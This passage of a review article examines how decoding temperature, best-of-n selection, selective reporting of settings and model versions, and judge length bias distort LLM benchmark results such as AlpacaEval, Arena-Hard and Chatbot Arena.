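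Song and colleagues illustrate the maths result with a problem about a boy whose ten karate classes cost $60 in total. His parents will not sign him up again if the cost exceeds $10 per class attended, so he can miss at most four. Qwen2-7B answered correctly with greedy decoding but incorrectly in 89% of 128 samples. However, the greedy solution calculates a price of $6 per class and then subtracts that 6 from the ten classes, so it reaches the correct answer through invalid reasoning. The drop over the whole test is better evidence that sampling hurts reasoning.

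Judge scores can also rise while coding performance falls. The setting that added 2.4 points to Llama's AlpacaEval score took 26.7 points off its HumanEval score. Song and colleagues report that at temperature 1.5, Llama struggled to solve the maths and programming problems at all but still did relatively well on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. A developer who tuned the temperature on AlpacaEval alone could therefore make the model much worse at code while slightly improving its leaderboard score.

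Differences in answer length explain little of this. Sampled answers were usually slightly longer than greedy ones. On AlpacaEval, they were 4% longer for Llama and less than 1% longer for the three Yi models, but 2% shorter for Qwen. Mistral's answers grew the most, by 15%, yet it was the only model whose AlpacaEval score fell. On Arena-Hard, scores fell for both Qwen (by 7.6 points) and Llama (by 5.1), although Qwen's answers became 4% longer and Llama's became 3% shorter.

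### The repetition penalty

Song and colleagues also varied the repetition penalty for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The default value of 1, which means no penalty, was best or close to it on most benchmarks. A penalty of 1.2 marginally improved the AlpacaEval score, which they suggest may be due to GPT judges' preference for more concise answers.

That explanation is untested and fits poorly with other evidence. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, its AlpacaEval win rate fell by more than half, and the score Song and colleagues report is already corrected for length. The penalty might instead help by making the prose less repetitive, but they did not test that either.

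On GSM8K the best repetition penalty was 0.9, which encourages the model to reuse tokens. Song and colleagues point out that a maths solution often has to repeat the numbers in the question, which is a plausible explanation because their penalty counts tokens in the prompt as well as in the answer so far. Like temperature, the same penalty can help on a judge-scored benchmark and hurt on a test with known answers.

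### One benchmark name, many settings

Papers on preference optimisation do not share a standard decoding setting. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) proposes BPO, a family of training objectives that includes DPO as a special case, and uses the decoding parameters of SimPO, a widely used 2024 variant of DPO that drops the reference model. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) breaks about ten DPO variants into their components and combines the ones that help. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) re-implements Direct Nash Optimization, which trains a model over several rounds on its own answers, rated by a stronger model. All three papers report results under the name AlpacaEval 2.

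| Study | Decoding | Judge | Opponent | Scores for competing methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | SimPO's parameters | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | copied from two earlier papers (Llama 3 results) |
| Yuan and colleagues | temperature 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the model | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | rerun, partly from SimPO's released models |
| Zhao and colleagues | temperature 0.7, top-p 0.1, up to 4,096 new tokens | GPT-4 Turbo; Llama 3 70B | GPT-4 Turbo | rerun |
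| Haldar and colleagues | greedy, up to 1,024 new tokens | GPT-4.1 mini | the same model before training | rerun |
| Tsai and colleagues | temperature 0.001, up to 4,096 new tokens | GPT-4o | GPT-4o; GPT-4 (0613) | rerun |

The listed temperatures are a poor guide to how random the answers were. Zhao and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, the same as Yuan and colleagues used for one group of Mistral models. But Zhao and colleagues also set top-p to 0.1, which keeps only the most likely token whenever its probability is at least 10%. Chat models have narrow distributions, so this happens at most steps, and the decoding was almost greedy. Tsai and colleagues also decoded almost greedily, because their temperature of 0.001 turns a logit lead of 0.01 into a lead of 10, or odds of about 22,000 to 1. Three of the five studies therefore used greedy or nearly greedy decoding, but each described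 it differently.

Some papers also report the temperature used to generate training data. Tsai and colleagues sampled their model's training answers at temperature 0.7 with a top-p of 0.95, then evaluated the model at temperature 0.001. The sampling settings for the training data affect the model's weights, so they are part of the training being tested. Only the evaluation temperature counts as a decoding setting when comparing scores.

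The length limit can affect a model's score differently before and after training. In Tsai and colleagues' experiments, the average answer from a Mistral 7B model grew from 1,375 characters to 7,506 over three rounds. At roughly four characters per token, a 1,024-token limit would cut off answers at around 4,000 characters, leaving most of the original model's answers whole but truncating many of the trained model's. Even with a limit of 4,096 tokens, about 5% of the answers from their trained Llama model reached the limit or came close. A tight limit would probably understate what this training did to the score, though the size of the effect would depend on how much the judge marks down unfinished answers. A generous limit would let the extra length count.

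Greedy decoding may have inflated the win rates that Haldar and colleagues report against the raw pretrained model. Shi and colleagues found that raw models are prone to repetition under greedy decoding, so some of the wins may have come from repetitive answers that sampling might have prevented. Haldar and colleagues' sample answers include a case that they label "repetitive degeneration". Their ranking of training methods is more reliable than the size of the win rates, because every method was compared with the same raw model.

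### Copied scores and rerun scores

Kim and colleagues copied the competing scores in their main Llama 3 table from the papers on SimPO and f-PO. This is less risky because they used SimPO's decoding parameters for their own model, but it still assumes that nothing else changed between the two evaluations, such as the generation software or the judge behind the company's interface. They also note that two of the copied results come from models trained on an older version of the preference data.

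Rerunning the competing methods removes the mismatch in decoding, but a team may tune its rivals' methods less carefully than its own. In Tsai and colleagues' reruns, two established methods, SPPO and online DPO, scored below the untrained model, with length-controlled win rates of 31.3% and 29.9% compared with its 31.7%. Tsai and colleagues had tried only two learning rates and draw no conclusion about those methods. In their experiments, the choice between the two rates alone moved win rates against GPT-4 by 5 to 10 points, which is similar to the largest change Song and colleagues found between greedy decoding and sampling, 7.6 points.

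Three of the studies trained the same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with DPO and SimPO as comparison methods. The table shows the length-controlled win rates they report against GPT-4 Turbo, with the same judge.

| Training method | Kim and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues, one pass over the data | Zhao and colleagues, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.2 | 40.9 | 38.0 | 43.7 |
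| SimPO | 53.7 | 46.0 | 48.0 | 48.4 |
| The study's own method | 55.9 | 49.5 | 48.1 | 51.7 |

DPO's scores span more than 10 points, while each new method leads SimPO by 0.1 to 3.5 points. Each team ranks its own method first, but the SimPO score that Kim and colleagues copied is higher than the best result in either of the other two studies. Yuan and colleagues retrained RainbowPO and scored it at 46.7%, below the 51.7% that its developers report after three passes over the data. If Yuan and colleagues had copied that figure, their own method, HyPO, would have come second at 49.5%.

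Decoding is only one possible explanation for these differences, because the preference data, the number of passes and the tuning also differed. In Kim and colleagues' table, an older version of SimPO scores 44.7%, nine points below the newer one, and they attribute the older version to an earlier dataset. The published scores disagree even without preference training. Zhao and colleagues list Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 22.9%, Kim and colleagues at 26.0%, and Song and colleagues at 26.8% with greedy decoding and 29.2% with sampling. Decoding can hardly explain the gap between 22.9% and 26.8% if Zhao and colleagues used their nearly greedy setting for this model too. Something else in the pipeline, perhaps the prompt format or the software version, can evidently move the score by several points.

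### Which gains are large enough to survive

In Kim and colleagues' table, BPO leads SimPO by 2.2 points on the length-controlled score, 4.0 on the raw AlpacaEval score and 1.5 on Arena-Hard. Switching the same starting model from greedy decoding to sampling moved the length-controlled score by 2.4 points and the Arena-Hard score by 5.1, so a mismatch in decoding could produce or cancel a lead of this size. It may not have done so here, since Kim and colleagues matched SimPO's settings, and the shifts were measured at a temperature of 1 on a model without preference training.

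Noise is a concern even when the settings match. BPO's lead of 2.2 points is about 1.8 times the standard deviation of the difference between two single runs, based on the variation Song and colleagues measured in the original Llama model. The true ratio may be higher, because preference training reduces the variation between runs. Repeating the generation a few times would settle this and take little compute. The error that the AlpacaEval software prints beside a length-controlled win rate can't replace these repeated runs because, as Tsai and colleagues point out, it describes the fit of the regression, not sampling error. In their evaluations, it was at most 0.26 points, while the error for the raw win rate was as high as 1.9.

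In Kim and colleagues' table, preference training with DPO raises Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 26.0% to 48.2% on AlpacaEval and from 22.3% to 35.2% on Arena-Hard. Both gains are well above any shift between greedy decoding and sampling that Song and colleagues recorded on the same benchmark, so decoding alone is very unlikely to explain them. Readers can reasonably believe that preference training changed the answers in ways this judge rewards and still doubt a paper's claim that its DPO variant is two points better than the previous one.

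### Is robustness to temperature an improvement?

Testing several temperatures gives firmer evidence about such a claim than testing one. Kim and colleagues did this on summaries of Reddit posts, following the setup of the original DPO paper. They trained the same fine-tuned GPT-J model with each method and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-preferred ones. Lower temperatures gave higher win rates, the opposite of the slight trend on AlpacaEval. This is another sign that the best temperature depends on the task. BPO led at every temperature tested. At 0.25 it won 61.0% of comparisons, against 47.0% for DPO and 52.5% for f-PO.

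Leading at every temperature is strong evidence, but it doesn't fully answer the objection that the same temperature can affect two models differently. That would require BPO's lowest score across the tested temperatures to be above DPO's highest, so that no choice of temperatures within that range could reverse the order.

Researchers sometimes treat a flat curve as a merit in its own right, and there is a practical case for this. Users and application developers often choose the temperature without testing it, so a model that holds up across settings is less likely to fail them. But a curve can be flat simply because the model's distribution is narrow. For a single choice of next token, let *z* be the logits and *r* the expected score after each possible token. Then the effect of temperature on the average score is

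$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{dT}=-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,z)}{T^2}$$

where the covariance is taken over the model's own token probabilities. If nearly all the probability is on one token, the covariance is close to zero whether that token is good or bad.

Suppose only one of two possible tokens leads to a good answer. If its logit is higher by 1, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises its probability from 73% to 88%. If its logit is higher by 4, the probability rises from 98% to almost 100%, so the model is better and more robust to the temperature change. If its logit is lower by 4, the probability stays below 2% at both temperatures, so the model is just as robust but nearly always wrong.

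So robustness is useful only together with a high score, and it can reduce the variety that users want, such as when they ask for several different story ideas. A sweep should therefore include a measure of diversity, such as the output entropy that Kim and colleagues report. On a dialogue task, entropy was 3.51 after supervised fine-tuning, 2.80 after DPO and 3.01 after the best version of BPO. That version's win rate against human-preferred answers was 57.0%, compared with 48.5% for DPO. On the summaries at temperature 0.25, BPO again had a higher win rate and higher entropy than DPO. Its advantage in these tests does not seem to come from extra sharpening.

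### The judge's own temperature

The judge is also a language model with its own temperature, which belongs to *J* in the notation above rather than to *d*. The same judge normally scores every model in a comparison, so its temperature cannot favour one model the way mismatched answer settings can. Haldar et al. and Tsai et al. both set it to 0. The choice matters little for the standard AlpacaEval 2 judge, because the software reads the probabilities of a one-token verdict instead of sampling one.

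Sampling such a one-token verdict at temperature 1 would give the same score on average as using the judge's probabilities, but with added noise. If the judge preferred the tested model with 60% probability on each of 805 prompts, the noise would have a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Temperature 0 removes this noise but turns every slight preference into a full win, which can change a ranking. Suppose the judge gives model X a 55% chance of winning on every prompt, and gives model Y 95% on six prompts in ten and 5% on the rest. Y leads 59 to 55 if the score averages these probabilities, but at temperature 0, X wins every prompt and leads 100 to 60.

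Real judges are unlikely to be so evenly balanced on every prompt. The more often a judge's probabilities are close to 0 or 1, the less it matters which procedure a benchmark uses. For judges that write out their reasoning first, as Arena-Hard's does, temperature can also change the reasoning and therefore the probabilities.

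## Selection among answers, settings and model versions

Sampling noise in a score does little harm when developers report a typical result, but they often produce several results and report the best. They may choose among answers to one prompt, decoding settings for a whole benchmark, or versions of a model before its release. In each case the published score is a maximum, which can be high because the selected option is better, because it scored well by chance, or because the selection method rewards the same features as the judge.

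### Choosing among answers

In best-of-n, a selector, usually a reward model, picks which of *n* answers to a prompt the developer submits.

Suppose the selector ranks answers exactly as the judge does, with no ties. Put the *n* candidates next to one more answer, drawn from the same model in the ordinary way. All *n* + 1 answers come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the judge's favourite. The extra answer beats all the others with probability 1/(*n* + 1), and in every other case best-of-n wins:

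$$P(\text{best-of-}n\text{ beats one draw})=1-\frac{1}{n+1}=\frac{n}{n+1}$$

When a judge selects the best of *n* = 16 answers and then compares it with one more draw from the same model, the selected answer wins 94% of the time. This rate doesn't depend on how good the model is or how much its answers differ. It would hold even if all 17 answers were nearly interchangeable, as long as the judge had a slight but consistent preference among them. AlpacaEval 2 reduces this effect by recording the judge's probability instead of a win or a loss. If the judge always gave 60% to the answer it preferred, best-of-16 would score 59% against a single draw.

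A similar argument shows how far best-of-n moves a model from its usual behaviour. For an answer *y*, let *u* be the share of the model's answers that the selector ranks below *y*. For *y* to win, the other *n* − 1 draws must all rank below it, which happens with probability *u*^(*n*−1), and any of the *n* draws could have been *y*. So if π is the model's ordinary distribution, the selected answers follow

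$$\pi_n(y)=n\,u^{\,n-1}\,\pi(y)$$

The KL divergence is the average of log(*n* *u*^(*n*−1)) over selected answers. For those answers the average of log *u* is −1/*n*, which gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi)=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

This value is an upper bound when some answers tie or repeat, as they do in practice. It is measured in nats, the equivalent of bits for natural logarithms.

| *n* | Win probability against one draw | KL bound (nats) |
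|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98% | 3.17 |

The factor *n* *u*^(*n*−1) is at most *n*, so best-of-16 can make an answer at most 16 times as likely as before. If the model gives an excellent answer once in a million draws, best-of-16 will submit it at most 16 times in a million. A large win rate can therefore accompany a small change in behaviour, and the 94% reflects how win rates work more than how much the answers improved.

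### When the selector is imperfect

A real selector's scores correlate only imperfectly with the judge's, and a simple calculation shows how this affects the win rate. Suppose that, across the model's answers to a prompt, both sets of scores follow normal distributions with correlation ρ. Best-of-16 then beats a single draw 94% of the time at ρ = 1, about 74% at ρ = 0.5, and about 62% at ρ = 0.25. With no correlation, the selection is a random pick and wins half the time.

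The correlation might come from a shared eye for accuracy, or from a shared liking for long answers. Either would raise the win rate.

SambaNova's Samba-CoE-v0.2 has two entries on AlpacaEval 2's public leaderboard, one with best-of-16 selection and one without. Selection raised the raw win rate by 5.2 points, from 21.8% to 27.0%, and the length-controlled win rate by 3.9 points, from 27.6% to 31.5%. By the length correction's estimate, about a quarter of the raw gain was due to length.

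These gains are small next to the 94% above, partly because the opponent is a stored answer from GPT-4 Turbo and not another draw from the same system. They are also well short of what a perfect selector could achieve if draws were independent. With a 21.8% chance of beating the baseline on each draw, 16 independent draws would include at least one winner on 98% of prompts. Either the selector often missed the answer the judge would have rated highest, or the system's answers to a given prompt tended to win or lose together, and probably both happened. Even so, the 3.9-point gain is larger than any of the leads over SimPO (0.1 to 3.5 points) that the three studies in the previous section reported for their new training methods.

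Selection can also make answers more correct. Song and colleagues drew repeated answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had public reward models choose among them. On the GSM8K maths problems, using a reward model to choose among only eight samples was enough to lift Llama above GPT-4 Turbo. With single greedy answers, Llama had scored 67.6% against GPT-4 Turbo's 84.5%. Song and colleagues also tested an oracle, which picks a correct answer whenever the samples include one. No deployed system can use the oracle, because it needs the answer key. With it, Llama beat GPT-4 Turbo on GSM8K, on the MMLU exam questions and on the HumanEval programming problems. The reward models scored well below the oracle, so they must often have passed over a correct answer.

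In one programming experiment, selecting among answers raised the judge's scores and did almost nothing else. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, write 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems. The same model then judged each program from the problem statement and the code, without a reference solution. Zhou also ran every program against unit tests hidden from the judge.

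| | One program | Best of 16 by the judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that pass the unit tests | 27% | 29% |
| Judge approval minus unit-test passes | 20 points | 59 points |

Adding the two rows gives the judge's approval rate, which rose from about 47% to about 88%. That rise is nearly automatic, because the procedure submits an approved program whenever the judge approves any of the 16. The two-point change in unit-test passes is more informative. This judge's approval of a program was almost no guide to whether it worked.

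A larger, 8-billion-parameter judge from the same family did better on the same programs, but a gap of 38 points remained after selection. Zhou reduced the gap to 23 points by making the judge commit to its own solution before using the candidate. The same instruction made the small judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. Zhou also trained models on their own verdicts. In one experiment on grade-school maths, in a format that suppressed written reasoning, the judge's approval rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Selection without training also produced this pattern.

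These judges are weak by current standards, and stronger ones would catch more of the errors. Still, the reward models in Song and colleagues' maths result could often tell right answers from wrong ones, while Zhou's small judge mostly could not, and a higher judge score alone would look the same in both cases.

### Choosing among settings

Picking the best of several settings inflates a score in the same way as picking the best of several runs, even if none of the settings makes any real difference. If the scores are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected highest of *n* scores is

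$$\mu+\sigma m_n,\qquad m_n=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\;n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative probability. The factor *n*φ(*z*)Φ(*z*)^(*n*−1) has the same form as the best-of-n formula above, and for the same reason: one score has to be *z* and the other *n* − 1 have to be lower. The table uses a standard deviation of 0.9 points, which is typical of what Song and colleagues measured between AlpacaEval runs.

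| Runs tried | *m_n* | Expected excess of the best run over the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.5 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.0 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.4 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.7 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.0 points |

The best of ten equally good runs should thus score about 1.4 points above the true average. Most of this inflation comes from the first few runs. A team with ten runs has an expected advantage of 1.4 points over a rival with one, but only 0.3 over a rival with five.

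Some settings really are better than others, of course. Let τ be the standard deviation of the settings' true scores and σ that of the noise, both normal. On average, the share of the winner's lead that would survive a rerun is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

If real differences and noise are equally large, half of the winning setting's lead should disappear in a rerun. This check takes little compute, and one such rerun exists in the dispute over min-p.

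### The min-p dispute

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) presented min-p, which drops tokens far less likely than the most likely one, as a way to get varied text at high temperatures without losing coherence. The paper was the 18th highest-scoring submission at ICLR 2025. In its creative-writing test, GPT-4 Turbo judged each text from openchat-3.5 against one that openchat-3.5 had produced by ordinary sampling at temperature 1.

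In the original results at temperature 1, min-p had a win rate of 52.01% and top-p had 50.07%. At temperature 1.5, min-p reached 56.54%, the highest win rate in the study. Each complete run had about 700 comparisons, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3.7 points either way. The difference at temperature 1 was well within that margin.

Schaeffer and colleagues then found that this difference depended on which scores Nguyen and colleagues had chosen to print. Nguyen and colleagues had printed the higher of two min-p scores (52.01% at a threshold of 0.05, against 50.14% at 0.1) and the lower of two top-p scores (50.07% at *p* = 0.9, against 50.43% at 0.98). With the opposite choices, top-p would have led by 0.3 points. The full results that Nguyen and colleagues later published include six min-p and top-p settings at temperature 1. Five of them scored between 50.07% and 50.43%, and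 the sixth scored the 52.01% used in the headline comparison.

Min-p also had about twice as many attempts as top-p, with 17 runs in the published table against nine. Four of the top-p runs were at temperature 1.5, where top-p won only 0% to 24% of its comparisons, which leaves five runs with a realistic chance of being its best. If all the remaining settings were equally good and their errors independent, comparing the best of 17 runs with the best of five would give min-p an expected lead of about 1.2 points. Its actual lead was 5.3 points.

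Unequal tuning therefore explains only part of that lead, and luck probably explains more. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated their best setting with a different random seed, the win rate fell from 56.54% to 52.86%, and the length-corrected win rate fell from 58.12% to 53.84%. The rerun scored only 1.6 points above the best top-p result.

All six runs in the table with a fixed temperature of at least 1.5 and a min-p threshold of at least 0.1 scored between 52.6% and 56.6%, above every top-p run. These results are not independent, because the runs share the same prompts and baseline, but min-p may still have a benefit of two or three points in this kind of writing.

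Schaeffer and colleagues' equal-budget sweep, described earlier, removed this tuning advantage. It tested 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, six thresholds for each truncation rule and three random seeds on GSM8K. Nguyen and colleagues objected that the sweep used a prompt format meant only for Llama models, although the command came from Nguyen and colleagues' own public notebook. Min-p came out ahead on two models, but only when the sweep was repeated with the standard format. The sweep is strong evidence against a general advantage for min-p, but it covered only maths problems and can't settle whether min-p is better for stories.

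Nguyen and colleagues defend comparing samplers at a fixed temperature, arguing that users commonly choose the temperature themselves. But their results for Mistral 7B on GSM8K depend heavily on which temperature is fixed. At temperature 1.5, min-p solved 18.4% of the problems and top-p solved 0.7%. At temperature 0.7, top-p was slightly ahead, at 36.1% to 35.2%. Min-p is clearly the better choice for a user who insists on the higher temperature, but a user who wants correct answers would do better to lower it, and then the choice of sampler hardly matters.

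### The human ratings

There was the same disagreement about the human evidence. Nguyen and colleagues had 54 people rate the quality and diversity of stories by Llama 3 70B on a scale of 1 to 10. They concluded that min-p "consistently scored higher" than top-p and supported this with a single statistical test on the pooled ratings.

Schaeffer and colleagues reexamined the raw data and found that the original paper had omitted raters' scores for plain temperature sampling, which made up a third of the total. The pooled test also included a condition with top-p set to 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding. This setting produced three near-identical stories, which raters scored 2.40 for diversity at temperature 1, compared with 5.83 for min-p in the matching condition. Choosing a poor setting for the competing method affects a comparison in the same way as choosing a good one for the new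 method.

Schaeffer and colleagues left that condition out and ran 12 tests of whether min-p beat plain sampling or top-p. Five were significant at the 5% level. Because some of the 12 could pass by chance, they applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. After the correction, only min-p's advantage in quality over plain sampling at temperature 3 remained significant. In their written comments, more raters named plain sampling as their favourite than named min-p.

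Nguyen and colleagues replied with a revised paper and a second study. The revision adds the missing ratings and changes the top-p win rate to 50.43%. For the new study, they switched software because the first program applied temperature after discarding tokens, which weakens the effect of any truncation rule. They also used more sensible top-p values of 0.9 and 0.95, used one complete story per setting instead of three short extracts, and told raters to penalise incoherence.

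| Temperature | Plain sampling | Top-p = 0.9 | Min-p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.43 | 6.67 | 7.57 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 7.37 | 7.50 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 1.23 | 5.80 |

Min-p's advantage at temperature 3 is very large, and Nguyen and colleagues think it confirms their main claim. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that min-p clearly wins only at temperatures where every method scores worse than it does at lower ones. Min-p's best quality score, 7.57, is close to the best scores for plain sampling and top-p, given standard errors of 0.2 to 0.3.

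The diversity result is less clear because the two groups disagree about one score. Nguyen and colleagues report 7.80 for min-p with a threshold of 0.05 at temperature 2, which would be the highest of any sampler. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the public data give 5.80. If 5.80 is correct, min-p's best score is 7.10, compared with 6.97 for top-p.

On balance, min-p makes very high temperatures usable, and both groups' evidence is consistent with that. The broader claim that it produces better text than a well-tuned alternative depended heavily on which settings Nguyen and colleagues tried and which scores they reported.

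### Choosing among versions of a model

Developers also choose among models, because near the end of training they usually have several candidates that differ slightly in data or tuning and have to release one. If a developer can test all of them privately on a public leaderboard, it can publish only the highest score.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this practice on Chatbot Arena. People cast the votes there, so the problem would exist even if language-model judges were perfect. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 of the site's paired comparisons and asked each anonymous model which organization had made it. On the main leaderboard they traced 27 unreleased models to Meta, 10 to Google, 7 to Amazon and none to academic laboratories. Meta had 16 more on the leaderboard for image tasks. These counts are accurate only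 if the models identified their makers correctly. Many of the co-authors work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this.

To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues simulated a developer that tests many variants with an average rating of 1200 and publishes only the best. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in their summary, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the detailed account. These figures can't both come from the same simulation, because testing more variants can only raise the expected maximum.

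A rough calculation helps to interpret either number. A model with *N* votes against evenly matched opponents has a rating error of about

$$\frac{400}{\ln 10}\cdot\frac{2}{\sqrt{N}}\approx\frac{347}{\sqrt{N}}$$

With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a rating is 6.3 points. The highest-scoring of 10 identical variants would be expected to score about 10 points too high, and the highest of 20 about 12. A gain of 50 or 100 points therefore requires variants that differ in how much voters like them. By the expected-maximum formula, the variants' ratings would need a standard deviation of about 27 points for a 50-point gain and 65 for a 100-point gain.

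In that case most of the gain would remain in a new round of voting, because the company has found the version that voters prefer. The objection is then mainly to unequal access to testing rather than to luck. In another of Singh and colleagues' simulations, a developer with a weaker family of models overtook one with a stronger family because it could test many versions while its competitor submitted only one.

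They also ran an experiment on the live site, where they entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names without telling the organisers. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable, but a company could still have published the higher rank. Two different candidates for Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. If the published margins are the usual 95% intervals, that gap is about twice its standard error, so at least some of it is probably real.

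Testing more variants privately also lets a developer collect more of the prompts that Arena's visitors type. Singh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of data and tested it on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the opponent. The model won 23.5% of comparisons when trained with no Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. Its score on the MMLU exam questions fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. The gain in win rate came from training, but the model seems to have mostly got better at the kind of prompt on the test.

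LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, disputed the paper's conclusions. It replied that its policy on testing unreleased models was already public, that any developer could submit models, and that the simulation was unrealistic. It also defended withholding the scores of models the public could not use. The calculation above partly supports LMArena, because luck alone can't produce a 100-point gain when each model has thousands of votes. Votes after release also dilute the effect of luck. If a model has 3,000 votes when its developer picks it and then receives 3,000 more, the gain from luck falls by half. Neither point resolves the complaint that some companies tested dozens of versions while others did not know they could.

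### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models and advertised a second-place Arena rating of 1417 for Maverick. The rating came from what Meta called an experimental chat version, which was a different model from the Maverick that anyone could download.

LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the tested version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental model, updated its leaderboard policies and added the downloadable version, which entered at 32nd place.

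This gap came from a difference in θ between the model that earned the score and the model that Meta released, not from decoding. The votes were genuine, and the rating may have accurately measured the experimental version, but it was no guide to the version of Maverick that people could download. The 27 private models that Singh and colleagues counted date from the weeks before this launch, though the count does not establish how Meta chose the version it advertised.

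### When selection is legitimate

Selection is legitimate when it is part of the system that people use and the developer discloses it. A company that draws 16 answers to every request and sends the best one can fairly report its best-of-16 score, since users get the benefit and the company pays to generate and score all 16. The Samba-CoE entry meets the disclosure condition, because its leaderboard name includes "best-of-16". If a paper instead used best-of-16 for its newly trained model and a single draw for the old one, it could report a gain of several points that did not come from training. A claim about training requires the same *n* and the same selector for both models.

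Tuned settings are fair under similar conditions. The developer should ship the winning setting as the model's default and report a score from prompts that weren't used to choose it. On AlpacaEval, a team could tune on 400 of the 805 prompts and report the result on the other 405. The standard error would be about 40% larger than with all 805, but the luck that helped the setting win would no longer inflate the score.

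For model versions, the equivalent is to release the winning version and rank it only on votes cast after it was chosen. Luck in the private tests would then no longer inflate its score. The score would still depend on how many versions the developer was able to test, so that number should be reported with it.

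## When a judge's preference for length and style is a bias

Best-of-n raises a win rate most when the selector and the judge favour the same features, and many selectors and judges favour long, heavily formatted answers. This preference can be reasonable, since a complete answer is usually longer than an incomplete one and headings can make instructions easier to follow. It is a bias only to the extent that it exceeds what some standard of quality would justify.

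Some researchers use human raters as the standard and ask whether the judge favours long answers more than people do. Others control the content of paired answers and check whether extra words or formatting change the verdict. The choice of standard matters if people like padding, because a judge that matched their choices exactly would show no bias by the first standard but would still reward text that adds nothing.

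### Comparing the judge with human raters

Saito and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, first had GPT-4 compare answers from a small model, Vicuna-7B, to three creative prompts, such as a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did when the gap in word count was large. The longer answers might also have been better, so this did not establish a bias. They then tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which a person has chosen the better of two conversations with an assistant.

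For each pair, let *Y* be the rater's choice, *Y*′ the judge's choice and *S* the longer of the two. The measure of verbosity bias is

$$P(Y'\neq Y\mid S\neq Y)-P(Y'\neq Y\mid S=Y)$$

A judge's length bias can be measured as its rate of disagreement with the rater when the rater chose the shorter answer, minus its rate of disagreement when the rater chose the longer one. A judge that disagreed with half of the raters' choices of a shorter answer but only 17% of their choices of a longer one would score 0.33. A negative score would mean that the judge favours shorter answers. The measure adapts accuracy parity, a fairness criterion that requires a classifier to be equally accurate for two groups. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

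Saito and colleagues note that the measure records which answer is longer but not by how much, so opposite tendencies can cancel. A judge might favour the longer answer when the two are close in length and the shorter one when the gap is large, and still score zero. They recommend reporting the score together with a plot of the judge's agreement with raters against the length difference.

Zero is also the wrong reference point for this measure if people like long answers. Suppose two people each choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, independently of each other. The second person disagrees 60% of the time when the first chooses the shorter answer, and 40% of the time when the first chooses the longer one. The measure gives 0.2, although both have the same taste. The HH-RLHF raters tended to favour longer answers, and the dataset has only one human choice per pair, so there is no human-to-human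 score to subtract. In this simple model, raters would have to choose the longer answer at least 66% of the time for a shared taste to produce GPT-4's whole score of 0.328. Part of that score may therefore be ordinary disagreement between judges and people who like length equally.

Comparing how strongly judges and people favour longer answers avoids this problem. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, makes this comparison and finds large differences between models. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did and Llama 3.3 70B by 9.9 points more, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them by 1.9 points less. Across all judges, the average was 4.7 points more than people. When people called a pair a tie and the judge did not, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time, compared with the near 50% expected from a judge with no length preference. This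 rate ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish.

### Asking one model for more or less detail

Dubois and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo and five other models the concise and detailed instructions described earlier. The concise instruction still asked for all the necessary information. The table lists the raw win rates.

| Model | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (1106) | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
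| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 9.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106) | 7.4 | 9.2 | 12.8 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

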